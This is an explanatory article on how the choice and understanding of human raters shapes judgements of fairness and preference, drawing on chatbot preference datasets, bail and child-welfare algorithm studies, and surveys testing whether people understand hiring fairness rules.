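Model A is slightly better on average. A white panel sees a four-point gap and will usually pick A. A representative panel sees a gap of only 1.3 points, so with 100 members it will pick B by chance more often. Each time it picks B, the average falls slightly and non-white people gain five points. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the white panel was better.

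No panel could have pleased everybody. Even the most popular model in the US sample, when shown beside three others chosen at random, was a participant's favourite at most 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model.

The subject of the conversation also changed the ranking. The small open model zephyr-7b did very well in conversations about controversial topics and much less well when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the reverse. A developer can therefore change which model ranks first by changing the topic, even with the same raters.

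### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only choose between the answers on the screen. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If both answers are secular, a religious rater can only indicate which of the two they find better.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, with four answers to each. Three of the answers were chosen to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. Most of the requests used one of two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values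 Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to individual self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 language models in the study gave answers almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, a position that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

The variety among people may be somewhat overstated, because each participant saw only about seven requests for each scale, and someone who picked at random among the three answers would often score some way from the middle. But the finding about the models doesn't depend on how carefully participants answered. When Zhang and colleagues had a model write four answers independently, as is usual, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned traditional, and 30% contained one that leaned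 towards survival.

They then checked whether this limits what a chatbot can learn. They kept the messages and answers from PRISM but replaced the human votes with those of a language model that always voted for one set of values, such as the traditional one. Four standard training methods still failed to move a chatbot noticeably towards those values, because the answers were so similar. When a single model wrote all four answers together, instructed to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the originals on the chosen values about 70% to 90% of the time.

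Prolific's varied participants could disagree deeply about religion, and a model could still learn little about it from the PRISM data. The same is probably true of Anthropic's data, more than half of which came from comparisons between two answers by the same model. Recruiting better raters would not have solved this problem.

Zhang and colleagues used the new way of writing answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They hired these people through a data-labelling platform, separately from the YouGov survey, at $28 to $90 an hour. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, enough to tell a 5–5 split from a 9–1 split. For 44% of the comparisons, the raters also explained their choice in their own words.

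The method leaves one value judgement, what counts as diverse, to the model that writes the answers. The model's sets of answers included a traditional one 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time. That is a big improvement, but many raters still had no such answer to pick.

### Do demographics explain the disagreement?

One view is that raters' demographics matter little, because people of the same age, sex and race disagree with one another almost as much as they disagree with everyone else. Some of the evidence supports this. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, personal traits explained only a small share of the variation in ratings. Kirk and colleagues tested whether people's identities predicted what they talked about with the models, and only 11% of the links were statistically significant, though chance alone would give about 1% at the strict threshold they used.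 Participants from very different backgrounds often opened with nearly the same message. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

By contrast, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which annotators' demographics influenced what they judged offensive, and their social and political attitudes influenced what they judged sexist. In PRISM, one model fell four places in the ranking when only US participants were counted, and another rose seven places among participants in Africa. These shifts in ranking are weaker evidence than they seem, because Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from random samples of 100 people vary a lot by chance. The panel experiment is more convincing because it repeated the draw many times.

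Both views can be right, because a trait that says little about individual choices can still determine which answer wins. Suppose two groups of equal size choose between answers A and B, and 55% of the first group prefer A, compared with 45% of the second. Knowing someone's group barely helps to predict their choice, as it explains only 1% of the variation. But A will score higher if all the raters come from the first group, and B will if they all come from the second. Training then pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer.

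As in the surveys of AI values, a skewed sample distorts the results most where opinion is close to evenly divided, which it isn't on much of what people ask a chatbot. PRISM's participants overwhelmingly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, but were widely split on whether a model should reflect their own values. Twenty unrepresentative workers may be good judges of advice about a dog and a cat but poor judges of how to answer a question about abortion.

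Balancing the sample is worth doing for the second kind of question, but it won't make a small group reliable. The panels of 10 and 20 people in PRISM came from a census-matched sample, yet they chose badly more often than larger panels did.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't check any of this for recent models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies, covering releases up to August 2025. Only a few early projects at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave good information about how raters were hired and trained, and only those at OpenAI and Anthropic gave demographics. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention that data-work companies engage the people who choose between answers, but not who those people are.

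Secrecy between competitors is one likely reason. Another is that companies increasingly train models on answers and judgements written by other models, and some recent documents leave it unclear whether people's votes are still used at all. In Anthropic's version of this approach, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, which the company still has to choose. Readers can at least dispute the principles if the list is published, whereas the values of 20 anonymous workers appear only as patterns in their votes.

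Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. The model was about as accurate as human readers on a test set. Researchers gave some information about how they recruited people for about 90% of the tasks, but mentioned training the people they recruited for only 19%. Crowdsourcing accounted for 47% of tasks before 2022 and 25% from 2022 on, as researchers turned more to students, experts and other assistants.

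Reporting of raters' demographics has risen from almost nothing but is still rare. Between 2022 and 2025, papers gave the raters' ages for 7.3% of tasks, their gender for 8.3% and their political orientation for 0.7%, or 14 tasks out of 1,901. The real rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention human raters in the title or abstract. Readers who suspected that a dataset's raters were disproportionately young or liberal could almost never check, let alone reweight the votes as they could with the COVID-19 survey.

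## Bail and child welfare: do people with direct experience judge differently?

Even full demographic data wouldn't show whether raters have been through the kind of decision they are judging, which may matter more than their age or race. The kidney study, for instance, didn't recruit patients. Research on bail and child welfare offers some evidence that such experience changes people's judgements. If it does, a sample with few affected people can give the wrong answer however well it matches the census.

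### Which facts may a bail algorithm use?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Some courts use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked Americans on Prolific to rate, from 1 (unfair) to 7 (fair), how fair it would be for such a program to use each of eight facts about a defendant. The team dropped nine of the 363 participants for failing an attention check, 13 for skipping background questions and 12 for giving their politics as "other", which left 329.

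Participants answered five yes-or-no questions about whether they had heard of COMPAS, had worked or studied in a field related to law or crime, had close friends or relatives who had done so, had served on a jury, or had attended a bail hearing. About 48 people (14.6%) said they had attended a bail hearing, the experience closest to the bail decision itself. The question didn't cover why they attended, so defendants, their relatives, victims and law students would all have answered yes.

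The table shows how much each rating changed with politics and with having attended a hearing, after adjusting for the other traits.

| Fact about the defendant | One step more conservative (of four) | Attended a bail hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | +0.21 | −0.32 (not significant) |
| Description of the current charge | +0.21 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Degree of the current charge | +0.21 | −0.11 (not significant) |
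| Juvenile felonies | +0.35 | −0.82 |
| Juvenile misdemeanours | +0.41 | −0.70 |
| Age | +0.22 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Gender | +0.10 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Race | +0.19 | −0.13 (not significant) |

Politics affected almost every rating. On average, each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" added 0.24 points, so the two extremes were nearly a point apart. All the political groups still ranked the eight facts in much the same order. Having attended a bail hearing lowered the average rating by 0.26 points, which wasn't statistically significant. But on the two questions about juvenile records, it lowered ratings about as much as moving two steps towards the liberal end.

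This result could still be due to chance. Five kinds of experience and eight facts make 40 tests. If experience had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for juvenile felonies. The result for misdemeanours adds little evidence, because people who object to using one kind of juvenile record will mostly object to the other.

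If the effect is real, it matters most where opinion is close to the middle of the scale. For a political moderate aged 18 to 24 who is neither male nor white, has no degree and has had none of the five experiences, the researchers' model predicts a rating of 4.2 for the use of juvenile misdemeanours, just on the fair side of the midpoint. Having attended a hearing would lower the rating to 3.5, on the unfair side. For prior offences, the ratings would be 5.8 and 5.5, so a panel with no experience of bail and a panel with plenty of it would both judge their use fair.

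#### Different values or different facts?

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked people whether it was fair to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire. They surveyed 196 Mechanical Turk workers with "Masters" status and 380 people from a Survey Sampling International panel that roughly matched the census. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, 95% thought it fair to use the current charge, 71% thought it unfair to use education and behaviour at school, and opinion split 46% to 44% on personality. The panel members ranked the ten kinds of information in a similar order but agreed less with one another.

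Participants also judged each kind of information on eight properties, such as whether it was relevant, whether it was private and whether it could cause someone to break the terms of their bail. A single formula used these answers to predict whether a participant would call the information fair to use, with 88% accuracy for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues infer that people reason about fairness in much the same way but disagree about the facts, especially about cause and effect.

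People who have sat through bail hearings may object to using juvenile records in bail decisions because they know more about what such records reflect, even if they have the same values as everyone else. However, people may adjust their view of the facts to suit a verdict they have already reached, which would produce the same pattern.

### Does experience of discrimination matter?

The survey of AI values by Jakesch and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. Participants who reported having experienced discrimination rated fairness almost exactly as others did, with a difference of 0.004. They were no more likely to choose fairness over performance, though they were more likely to choose it over privacy. Politics was again a better predictor, with liberals 15.5% more likely than conservatives to choose fairness over performance.

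The two studies don't conflict, because they measured different things. Jakesch and colleagues asked people how important fairness is, while respondents to the bail survey judged what it permits. Two people can consider fairness equally important and still disagree about whether it is fair to use someone's juvenile record. Fairness also had a high baseline rating of about 0.8 out of 1, which left limited room for higher ratings.

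The studies also covered different experiences. Facing discrimination from a landlord or an employer has little to do with an algorithm that recommends films, whereas a bail hearing is where a bail algorithm would be used. Even so, attending a bail hearing affected answers only to particular questions, so a survey with only general questions about fairness could easily have missed the effect. Neither study included questions about the most direct experiences, such as having been a defendant or having been refused a bank loan.

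### Ninety minutes with a child-abuse algorithm

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used an algorithm called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide whether to investigate calls to its child-abuse hotline. For each call, the tool calculates a risk score from government records, including the family's past child welfare cases, criminal history and use of public assistance.

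In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), Cheng, Bullock and colleagues built an imitation of this tool with synthetic data and interviewed 12 people as they used it. Eight were social-work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and the other four were parents. Each video session took about 90 minutes, and participants received a $30 gift card.

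The interface had three views. One showed two cases side by side. Another arranged every case by its similarity to a chosen one, and participants could change how much each trait counted. The third showed how accurate the algorithm was for different groups, such as infants and adolescents. Participants thought aloud as they used the interface, and the interviewer asked them to explain their answers.

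The 12 participants began with 14 pairwise comparisons, much like those in the kidney survey. For each pair, they said whether the algorithm should give both cases the same classification or label only one high-risk. All 12 agreed on just one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six prioritized the younger child and five would have treated the cases equally.

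Participants also said whether a fair algorithm should follow each of three rules for traits such as race or age. They supported equal error rates across groups (equalised odds) in 67% of answers, labelling the same share of each group high-risk (statistical parity) in 43%, and ignoring the trait altogether in 42%.

#### What the answers meant

The interviews show that the people behind those percentages had interpreted the questions differently, which a fixed survey would have missed. When asked whether a fair algorithm should label equal shares of each group high-risk, some took this to mean that equal shares would be enough to make it fair. Others thought the question was whether an algorithm without equal shares must be unfair, or whether somebody should force the shares to be equal. One parent wanted to see similar shares but answered no because a fair algorithm need not have equal ones,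 although somebody else with the same opinion could have answered yes.

The word "prioritise" caused a more serious problem. One student wanted the algorithm to prioritise families of colour over white families, because such systems "should be targeted to help people" known to need it. In this exercise, prioritising a case meant labelling it high-risk, which in practice makes an investigation more likely. Someone who also wanted to make up for past discrimination but saw an investigation as a punishment would have given the opposite answer. A pairwise comparison would have counted the student's choice as a vote for sending more investigators to families of colour.

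Participants also asked for information that the cases didn't contain. One student pointed out that a family receiving public assistance might be struggling, or might be safer because of the support, depending on why they needed it. The same student cared less about equal error rates than about knowing where the algorithm was less accurate, so that staff could look for the cause.

Cheng and colleagues found no difference between the parents and the social-work students, but with only four parents they could hardly have found one. For ethical reasons, they didn't interview parents who had dealt with Allegheny's child welfare system, so the four were themselves proxies for the parents whom the tool scores. Two of them had only adult children, and none gave their race as Black, although the over-representation of Black children in foster care is one of the main worries about such tools.

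### Parents who had been through the system

Several of the same researchers then held seven online workshops with people who had direct experience, described in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Of the 35 participants, 14 were parents affected by the child welfare system, and many of the others worked in it. They discussed predictive tools across the United States and whether agencies should use them at all.

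Most participants opposed the current tools. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the tools would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. One parent described investigators strip-searching a child and going through the kitchen cabinets. Another had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency then investigated her and took her child away. For these parents, a more efficient way of choosing whom to investigate might not be an improvement.

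They also made suggestions that they could not have expressed by choosing between two cases. Several wanted to use the data to evaluate the agencies instead, by measuring how well caseworkers, foster homes and services performed. The head of a private agency, who had grown up in foster care, said that six past cases on a family's record meant the system had failed to help six times. Others suggested a tool to advise teachers and other people legally required to report suspected abuse on when not to report. Some wanted to give the money directly to families.

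We can't attribute the whole contrast with the 2021 interviews to experience, because the researchers also asked a broader question. Caseworkers in the workshops made many of the same criticisms as parents. Recruitment probably contributed too, since 13 participants came through an organisation for affected parents that also trains advocates. Parents who felt a caseworker had helped them would be less likely to join such a group.

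### Who counted as the community in Allegheny

Public agencies also use proxies when they consult people. For *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents about three public-sector systems, including eight about the Allegheny tool. In one of those eight, Allegheny County writes that community engagement was a priority throughout and that it held six meetings about the project, three of them early on to collect feedback from outside stakeholders.

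A separate evaluation lists the stakeholders as department staff, caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents lists participants from the families whose records the tool uses. Pandey and Saxena call this "proxy substitution", because the word "community" in the county's account refers mainly to professionals and organisations.

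The substitution seems to have affected which objections entered the official record. The evaluation describes a discussion of whether the tool would collect new data about families, in which the presenters answered that it used only data the county already had. Separate research with affected families had recorded a more basic complaint, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that the county considered or rejected this complaint.

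Parents may have attended the meetings without being mentioned in the documents, and some advocacy groups may have included affected parents. But a county that wanted to show how widely it had consulted would have had strong reason to mention them.

Researchers also sometimes study one group in place of the people affected. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) studied only caseworkers at one agency and lists the missing views of parents and foster children as a limitation.

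Caseworkers know things that a score leaves out. Pandey and Saxena cite an analysis which found that the Allegheny algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and white children, and that workers reduced it to 9%. Caseworkers are therefore good people to ask about the algorithm's mistakes, but they are poor substitutes for parents when the question is whether caseworkers have too much power.

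### When is an outsider a good proxy?

One argument for asking outsiders is that they are less self-interested. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Mechanical Turk workers were the affected community. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award "Masters" status, then showed each worker a randomly chosen pass or fail. Workers who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and passing or failing affected ratings more than being told whether the algorithm made more mistakes for some demographic groups than for others.

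If a small privilege on a website can affect people's judgements of fairness, losing a child to foster care surely can. But Wang and colleagues measured how people react to a verdict they have just received, which may differ from how they would judge a rule in advance. Self-interest also explains the bail survey's results rather poorly. People with a criminal record have an obvious reason to object to the use of prior offences, yet the only clear objection among those who had attended a hearing was to the use of juvenile records. White participants rated the use of juvenile felonies as less fair than other participants did, although young people of colour are much more likely to be arrested.

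The worry about self-interest is most convincing when affected people compete for something scarce. You wouldn't let 70-year-old patients alone decide whether a kidney should go to a 70-year-old or a 30-year-old, but a panel with patients of all ages would balance their interests without outsiders. Child welfare is harder, because a parent's interests can conflict with a child's and researchers rarely interview children. Stapleton and colleagues recruited only one former foster child and one adoptee, which is a reason to include people who are neither parents nor agency staff.

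Another argument is that the public pays for courts and child protection and has to live under their rules. This gives the public a strong claim to decide how much to spend, or whether a court may ever consider race. But this argument supports asking the public as a whole, which a convenience sample of Mechanical Turk workers did not represent.

#### What outsiders don't know

The main argument against outsiders is that they may not know what a decision does to people. Suppose an agency has to decide how likely abuse must be before it investigates. Let $c_F$ be the harm done by investigating a family where nothing is wrong, and $c_M$ the harm done by missing a case of abuse. If these are the only costs, the agency should investigate when the probability of abuse *p* satisfies

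$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

An outsider who pictures an investigation as a polite visit might think that missing a case is 20 times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, which puts the threshold for investigating at about a 5% risk. A parent who has seen investigators search a child might think it only four times as bad, which puts the threshold at 20%. They would disagree about every family whose risk falls between those thresholds, even if they cared equally about children.

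This is a problem for any question about how to trade one kind of harm against another. It matters less when everyone is familiar with the consequences, or when people with and without experience give the same answer, as they do on whether a court may consider the current charge. Researchers can also reduce the problem by telling outsiders what investigations involve, but reading a description is a weak substitute for having been through an investigation.

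The other objection is that outsiders bear none of the consequences, and better information doesn't change that. If they set the threshold too low, the mistake harms other people's families, and the outsiders may never hear about it. This objection matters most when the burden of a system falls mainly on one group, or when the question is whether the system should exist. It matters less when every option hurts some of the people affected, as in the choice between two kidney patients, because sharing the risk doesn't settle which option those people should choose.

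Asking affected people for their opinions only partly answers this objection, since an agency can listen and change nothing. Pandey and Saxena contrast Allegheny with Oakland, California, where the city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before approving surveillance technology. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

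### The difficulty of recruiting affected people

Researchers often use proxies because the people they want are hard to reach. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use a system or supplied its data. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts because emails to strangers often got no reply or led to short, disappointing collaborations.

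Money was one obstacle, because community organisations need payment for their staff's time as well as for the participants'. Another was the reputation of the researchers' universities, which had sometimes treated local people badly. One interviewee had left out an entire group because including it required ethics approval and could have added years to the project. The interviewee regretted this and thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

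Researchers met the same distrust in the child welfare workshops. One participant suspected that the inventors of the predictive tools were running the study to prepare for objections. Another asked the lead researcher whether he was there to help families or to publish a paper.

Kim and colleagues recommend building relationships with community groups long before a project needs participants. This makes recruitment easier, but the people a group introduces are still a convenience sample, and they may be more critical of the system than others it has affected. This matters little for finding out what objections exist, because one person is enough to raise an objection, but it is a serious flaw when estimating how many people share that objection.

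For some questions, an online platform can find affected people cheaply. The bail survey used Prolific's filters to seek out people who had served on a jury, been the victim of a crime or been to prison. At the survey's rate, finding 200 people who had attended a bail hearing would take about 1,370 participants and, at 80 pence each, cost roughly £1,100 before fees. The sample would still miss anyone who was in jail awaiting trial.

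## Fairness rules in hiring: testing whether respondents understand them

Even people with direct experience of a decision can misread a survey question about it, and their answers then misrepresent their values. This risk is greatest when the question concerns a mathematical rule. *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (Saxena, Huang et al., 2019) used Mechanical Turk to find out which of three definitions of fairness people prefer. The first requires treating similar people similarly, the second forbids favoring a worse candidate over a better one, and the third, calibrated fairness, requires giving people shares in proportion to their merit.

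The 2,000 workers never saw these definitions. They read about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants who differed only in their repayment rates. Each worker earned 20 cents for rating the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, giving each applicant half, or dividing the money in proportion to their rates.

The 200 workers in the first study rated the proportional split as fairer than equal halves for every pair of rates they saw. They also rated it as fairer than giving one applicant everything, unless the rates were very far apart. The other 1,800 workers also learned the applicants' race, and they too mostly preferred the proportional split. When one applicant was far more likely to repay, they thought it fairer to give him everything than to split the money equally, but only if he was Black. Saxena and colleagues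 conclude that people broadly support calibrated fairness and, to some extent, affirmative action.

They also point out that they tested the outcomes that the definitions allow, "not the definitions themselves". This matters because the proportional split always lies between the other two options, so workers who simply like a compromise would choose it. The proportional split is also a simplified version of calibrated fairness. The original definition divides the money according to how likely each applicant is to repay when the other doesn't. If the two repayments are independent, this gives quite different results from the proportional split.

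| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Original definition |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | $27,500 and $22,500 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | $38,889 and $11,111 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | $49,390 and $610 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | $50,000 and $0 |

In the last row, the original definition gives everything to one applicant, which was one of the alternatives to the proportional split. The workers may have understood the loan question, but the survey had no comprehension check to confirm it. Even if they did, a developer needs a rule that also covers cases nobody asked about, and someone who approves of one of a rule's outcomes may dislike others.

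### Three rules for one round of hiring

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) showed people a fairness rule for hiring and tested whether they understood it. They recruited 147 Americans in August 2019 and 349 in early 2020 through Cint, an online survey service, rather than Mechanical Turk.

The survey covered three rules for hiring. Demographic parity, which the child welfare interviews called statistical parity, requires a company to make offers to the same share of men as of women. Equal opportunity had two versions, each covering one kind of mistake. One requires the company to reject the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, and the other requires it to make offers to the same share of unqualified men as of unqualified women. Equalised odds requires both.

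An invented example shows how the rules come apart.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Offers | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Unqualified applicants with offers | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

This company satisfies equalised odds, and therefore both versions of equal opportunity, but it breaks demographic parity. It could fix that by making three more offers to women, but only one qualified woman is left, so at least two would go to unqualified women. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) raises the same objection to demographic parity. If all three offers went to unqualified women, the company would satisfy demographic parity but break equalised odds, because 40% of unqualified women would have offers, compared with 20% of unqualified men.

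### The nine-question score

Saha and colleagues' first study tested only demographic parity. Participants read the rule and two worked examples, then answered nine questions with the rule still on the screen. Two questions were multiple choice, four were true or false, and in three, participants judged whether a set of decisions obeyed the rule. In one question, a company with 100 male and 200 female applicants made offers to ten men, and participants had to work out how many women should get offers (20). In another, they had to say whether the rule always lets a manager hire only the most qualified applicants (it doesn't). Some participants instead answered the same questions about office awards or about lollipops for school art projects, and scored about as well.

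The average score was 6.2 out of 9, but someone who guessed every answer would average 4, because seven of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four.

Participants were told to use only the given rule. The 89 who said they had done so scored 7.09 on average. The 29 who said they had used their own ideas of fairness averaged 4.90, and the 28 who said they had combined the two averaged 4.68. These last two groups, which made up more than a third of the participants, did little better on average than guessing.

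In the second study, Saha and colleagues gave each participant one of four rules: demographic parity, equalised odds or one of the two versions of equal opportunity. A standard measure of whether the nine questions all test the same thing, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.71 in the first study to 0.38. The team dropped the worst questions for each rule, leaving four to eight, and scored participants by the share they answered correctly. The average score was 0.53, and guessing would give about 0.42.

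Participants with a bachelor's degree or more scored 0.14 higher than those who hadn't finished high school. The hardest rule was the version of equal opportunity about rejecting qualified applicants. Participants scored 0.11 lower on it than on demographic parity, and several wrote that they couldn't see why a company would reject qualified people.

The test may make that rule look harder to understand than it is. Only four questions remained for it, half of them multiple choice, so someone guessing at random would score about 0.05 lower on it than on demographic parity. One of the four also seems to contain a mistake. The correct answer refers to a pool with more qualified women than qualified men, but the published questionnaire adds in brackets that more women had *low* sales, and the survey defined applicants with low sales as unqualified.

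### People who understood less objected less

In the first study, participants who disagreed with the rule answered 7.02 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.50 for those who agreed with it. In the second, participants also rated how much they liked the rule, and those who understood it better again tended to like it less. The link was much weaker, with a correlation of −0.11, so understanding explained only about 1% of the variation in liking. Unreliable scores would make the measured correlation weaker than the true one, but the true one was probably still small.

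One explanation is that people have to understand a rule to notice its drawbacks, such as the offers to unqualified women in the example above. Another is that some participants were rating their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule. In the second study, half of the participants said they had relied at least partly on such ideas. If they also had those ideas in mind when they said whether they liked "the rule", that could explain why they disliked it less.

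A third possibility is that educated people both understand the rules better and dislike them for unrelated reasons. Correlations can't rule this out, but an experiment can, by changing only how well people understand something. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 818 people on Prolific, who looked at charts explaining why an algorithm that favoured men had approved or refused loans. Clearer charts improved understanding, made people more likely to see the algorithm as biased, and lowered their trust in it.

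This is good evidence that understanding can change an attitude, but the algorithm was biased, so people who understood it had reason to object. When Kaufman and colleagues made the algorithm fairer, trust went up. People may well like a good rule more when they understand it better.

A French survey found a difference in the opposite direction. Aymeric and Magdalou (2024), in *Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?*, asked 1,028 people whether moving income from a richer person to a poorer one makes a society more equal, as economists' standard measures assume. Participants compared pairs of income lists and accepted the principle in 38% of their answers. Four test questions had an obvious right answer because one list gave everybody the same income, but only 448 people got all four right. Those 448 accepted the principle in 52% of their answers, which implies a rate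 of about 27% for everybody else. Poor understanding can therefore make a principle look more or less popular than it is, and researchers need to measure it to correct for it.

#### Is the simplest rule the most popular?

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed Mechanical Turk workers two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the actual outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Demographic parity best matched the choices of 80 out of 100 workers when the algorithms predicted crime, and 73 out of 100 when they predicted skin cancer.

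But demographic parity is also the only rule tested that a worker can apply without looking at the actual outcomes. One worker explained that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning whether they did. The result could therefore reflect the workers' values or just the quickest way to read the screen.

Srivastava and colleagues checked this by calculating the figures for each rule and showing them to 20 more workers per scenario. Demographic parity still matched the answers of 17 workers in the crime scenario, but only nine in the skin cancer scenario, a fall from 73% to 45%. The samples are small, but a fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Workers' support for demographic parity looks fairly solid in the crime scenario, but some of their support in the cancer scenario probably arose because the other rules took effort to apply.

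People who prefer one fairness rule in one case may not prefer it in another. In *I think this is fair* (2025), only six participants chose the same fairness measures for every trait they considered.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Suppose that 40% of people would approve of a hiring rule if they understood it, but only half of them do. The other half misread it, and 70% of them approve of what they think it means. If $c$ is the share of people who understand, $a$ is approval among them and $m$ is approval among those who misread the rule, then

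$$\text{measured approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,m = 0.5 \times 40\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 55\%$$

The survey finds a majority for a rule that most people would reject. More respondents only make the wrong answer more precise:

| Respondents | Result in 95% of surveys |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 52% to 58% |
| 10,000 | 54% to 56% |

Weighting the sample to match the census wouldn't correct for respondents misreading the rule, and might increase the error. If people without a degree are more likely to misread the rule and the sample has too few of them, weighting gives their misreadings more influence on the results.

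Careless clicking distorts the result of a yes-or-no question less than misreading does. If the half who don't understand chose at random, they would split evenly and measured approval would be 45%. Random answers pull the result towards 50% but don't change which side has the majority. Misreading can reverse the majority, because people who misread a question in the same way all err in the same direction.

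Inattention sometimes adds noise to survey results without changing them much. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an international survey on AI regulation in which only about 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check. The results hardly changed when the researchers analysed only the 8,631 people who passed, whose preferences were slightly stronger. But passing an attention check shows only that someone read the question, and a participant can read a fairness rule carefully and still misunderstand it.

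### Explaining the rule better

The cheapest remedy is to try the survey on a few people first, although misunderstandings can be much harder to fix than to find. Before their first study, Saha and colleagues paid nine people $30 each for a session of about an hour and asked about their thinking after every question. Some were using their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule, so the researchers rewrote parts of the survey and added a question to detect this. Many participants in the full studies still did it.

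Plainer wording might make the hardest rule easier to understand. Saha and colleagues worded it in terms of qualified applicants who do *not* receive offers, which confused people. An equivalent rule is that the company must make offers to the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, because every qualified applicant either gets an offer or doesn't. Saha and colleagues didn't test that wording, but it would be easy to try.

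Training takes longer, and the most recent test in hiring is discouraging. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests jobs to different groups, using four measures that include demographic parity. They developed it with human resources (HR) workers, and after a pilot with five people they changed an example that had led to a misreading. They then recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers on Prolific.

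Participants took a tutorial of about nine minutes, then a test on how the measures and the dashboard's overall fairness score worked. The median score was 39.6%. After using the dashboard for about 17 minutes, they took the same test again, and the median was 43.2%. Some of that small gain may come from seeing the questions twice. The test was harder than Saha and colleagues' test and had mostly open questions, so we can't compare the scores directly. The HR employees did no better than the job seekers, so hiring experience doesn't ensure that people understand the measures.

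Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute for testing them. In Verheyden and colleagues' study, people's confidence in their understanding had a correlation of only 0.26 with their actual understanding. Confidence was much more closely related to how familiar they already were with fairness measures. In Saha and colleagues' second study, confidence was unrelated to the score.

Still, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst, and their test scores didn't predict who answered correctly. Those who spent longer on the task did better. This suggests that researchers could ask people to judge outcomes, as Saxena and colleagues did, and handle the mathematics themselves. People's approval of a fairness rule would be stronger evidence if the survey also showed them the outcomes they are likely to dislike, such as offers to unqualified applicants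 under demographic parity.

Testing whether respondents understand the rules takes time. Verheyden and colleagues paid respondents £9 an hour for sessions that averaged 71 minutes, or more than £10 per person, while the Mechanical Turk workers in the triage study spent less than 19 seconds on each comparison.

### Excluding people who don't understand

Researchers can instead test everyone and discard the answers of those who fail. In one experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) collected preferences of the kind used to train AI systems and dropped anyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension survey or ever preferred the worst possible outcome of a delivery task. Excluding people for their preferences is reasonable when the task has a known goal, but researchers can't exclude people from a fairness survey because of the rule they prefer.

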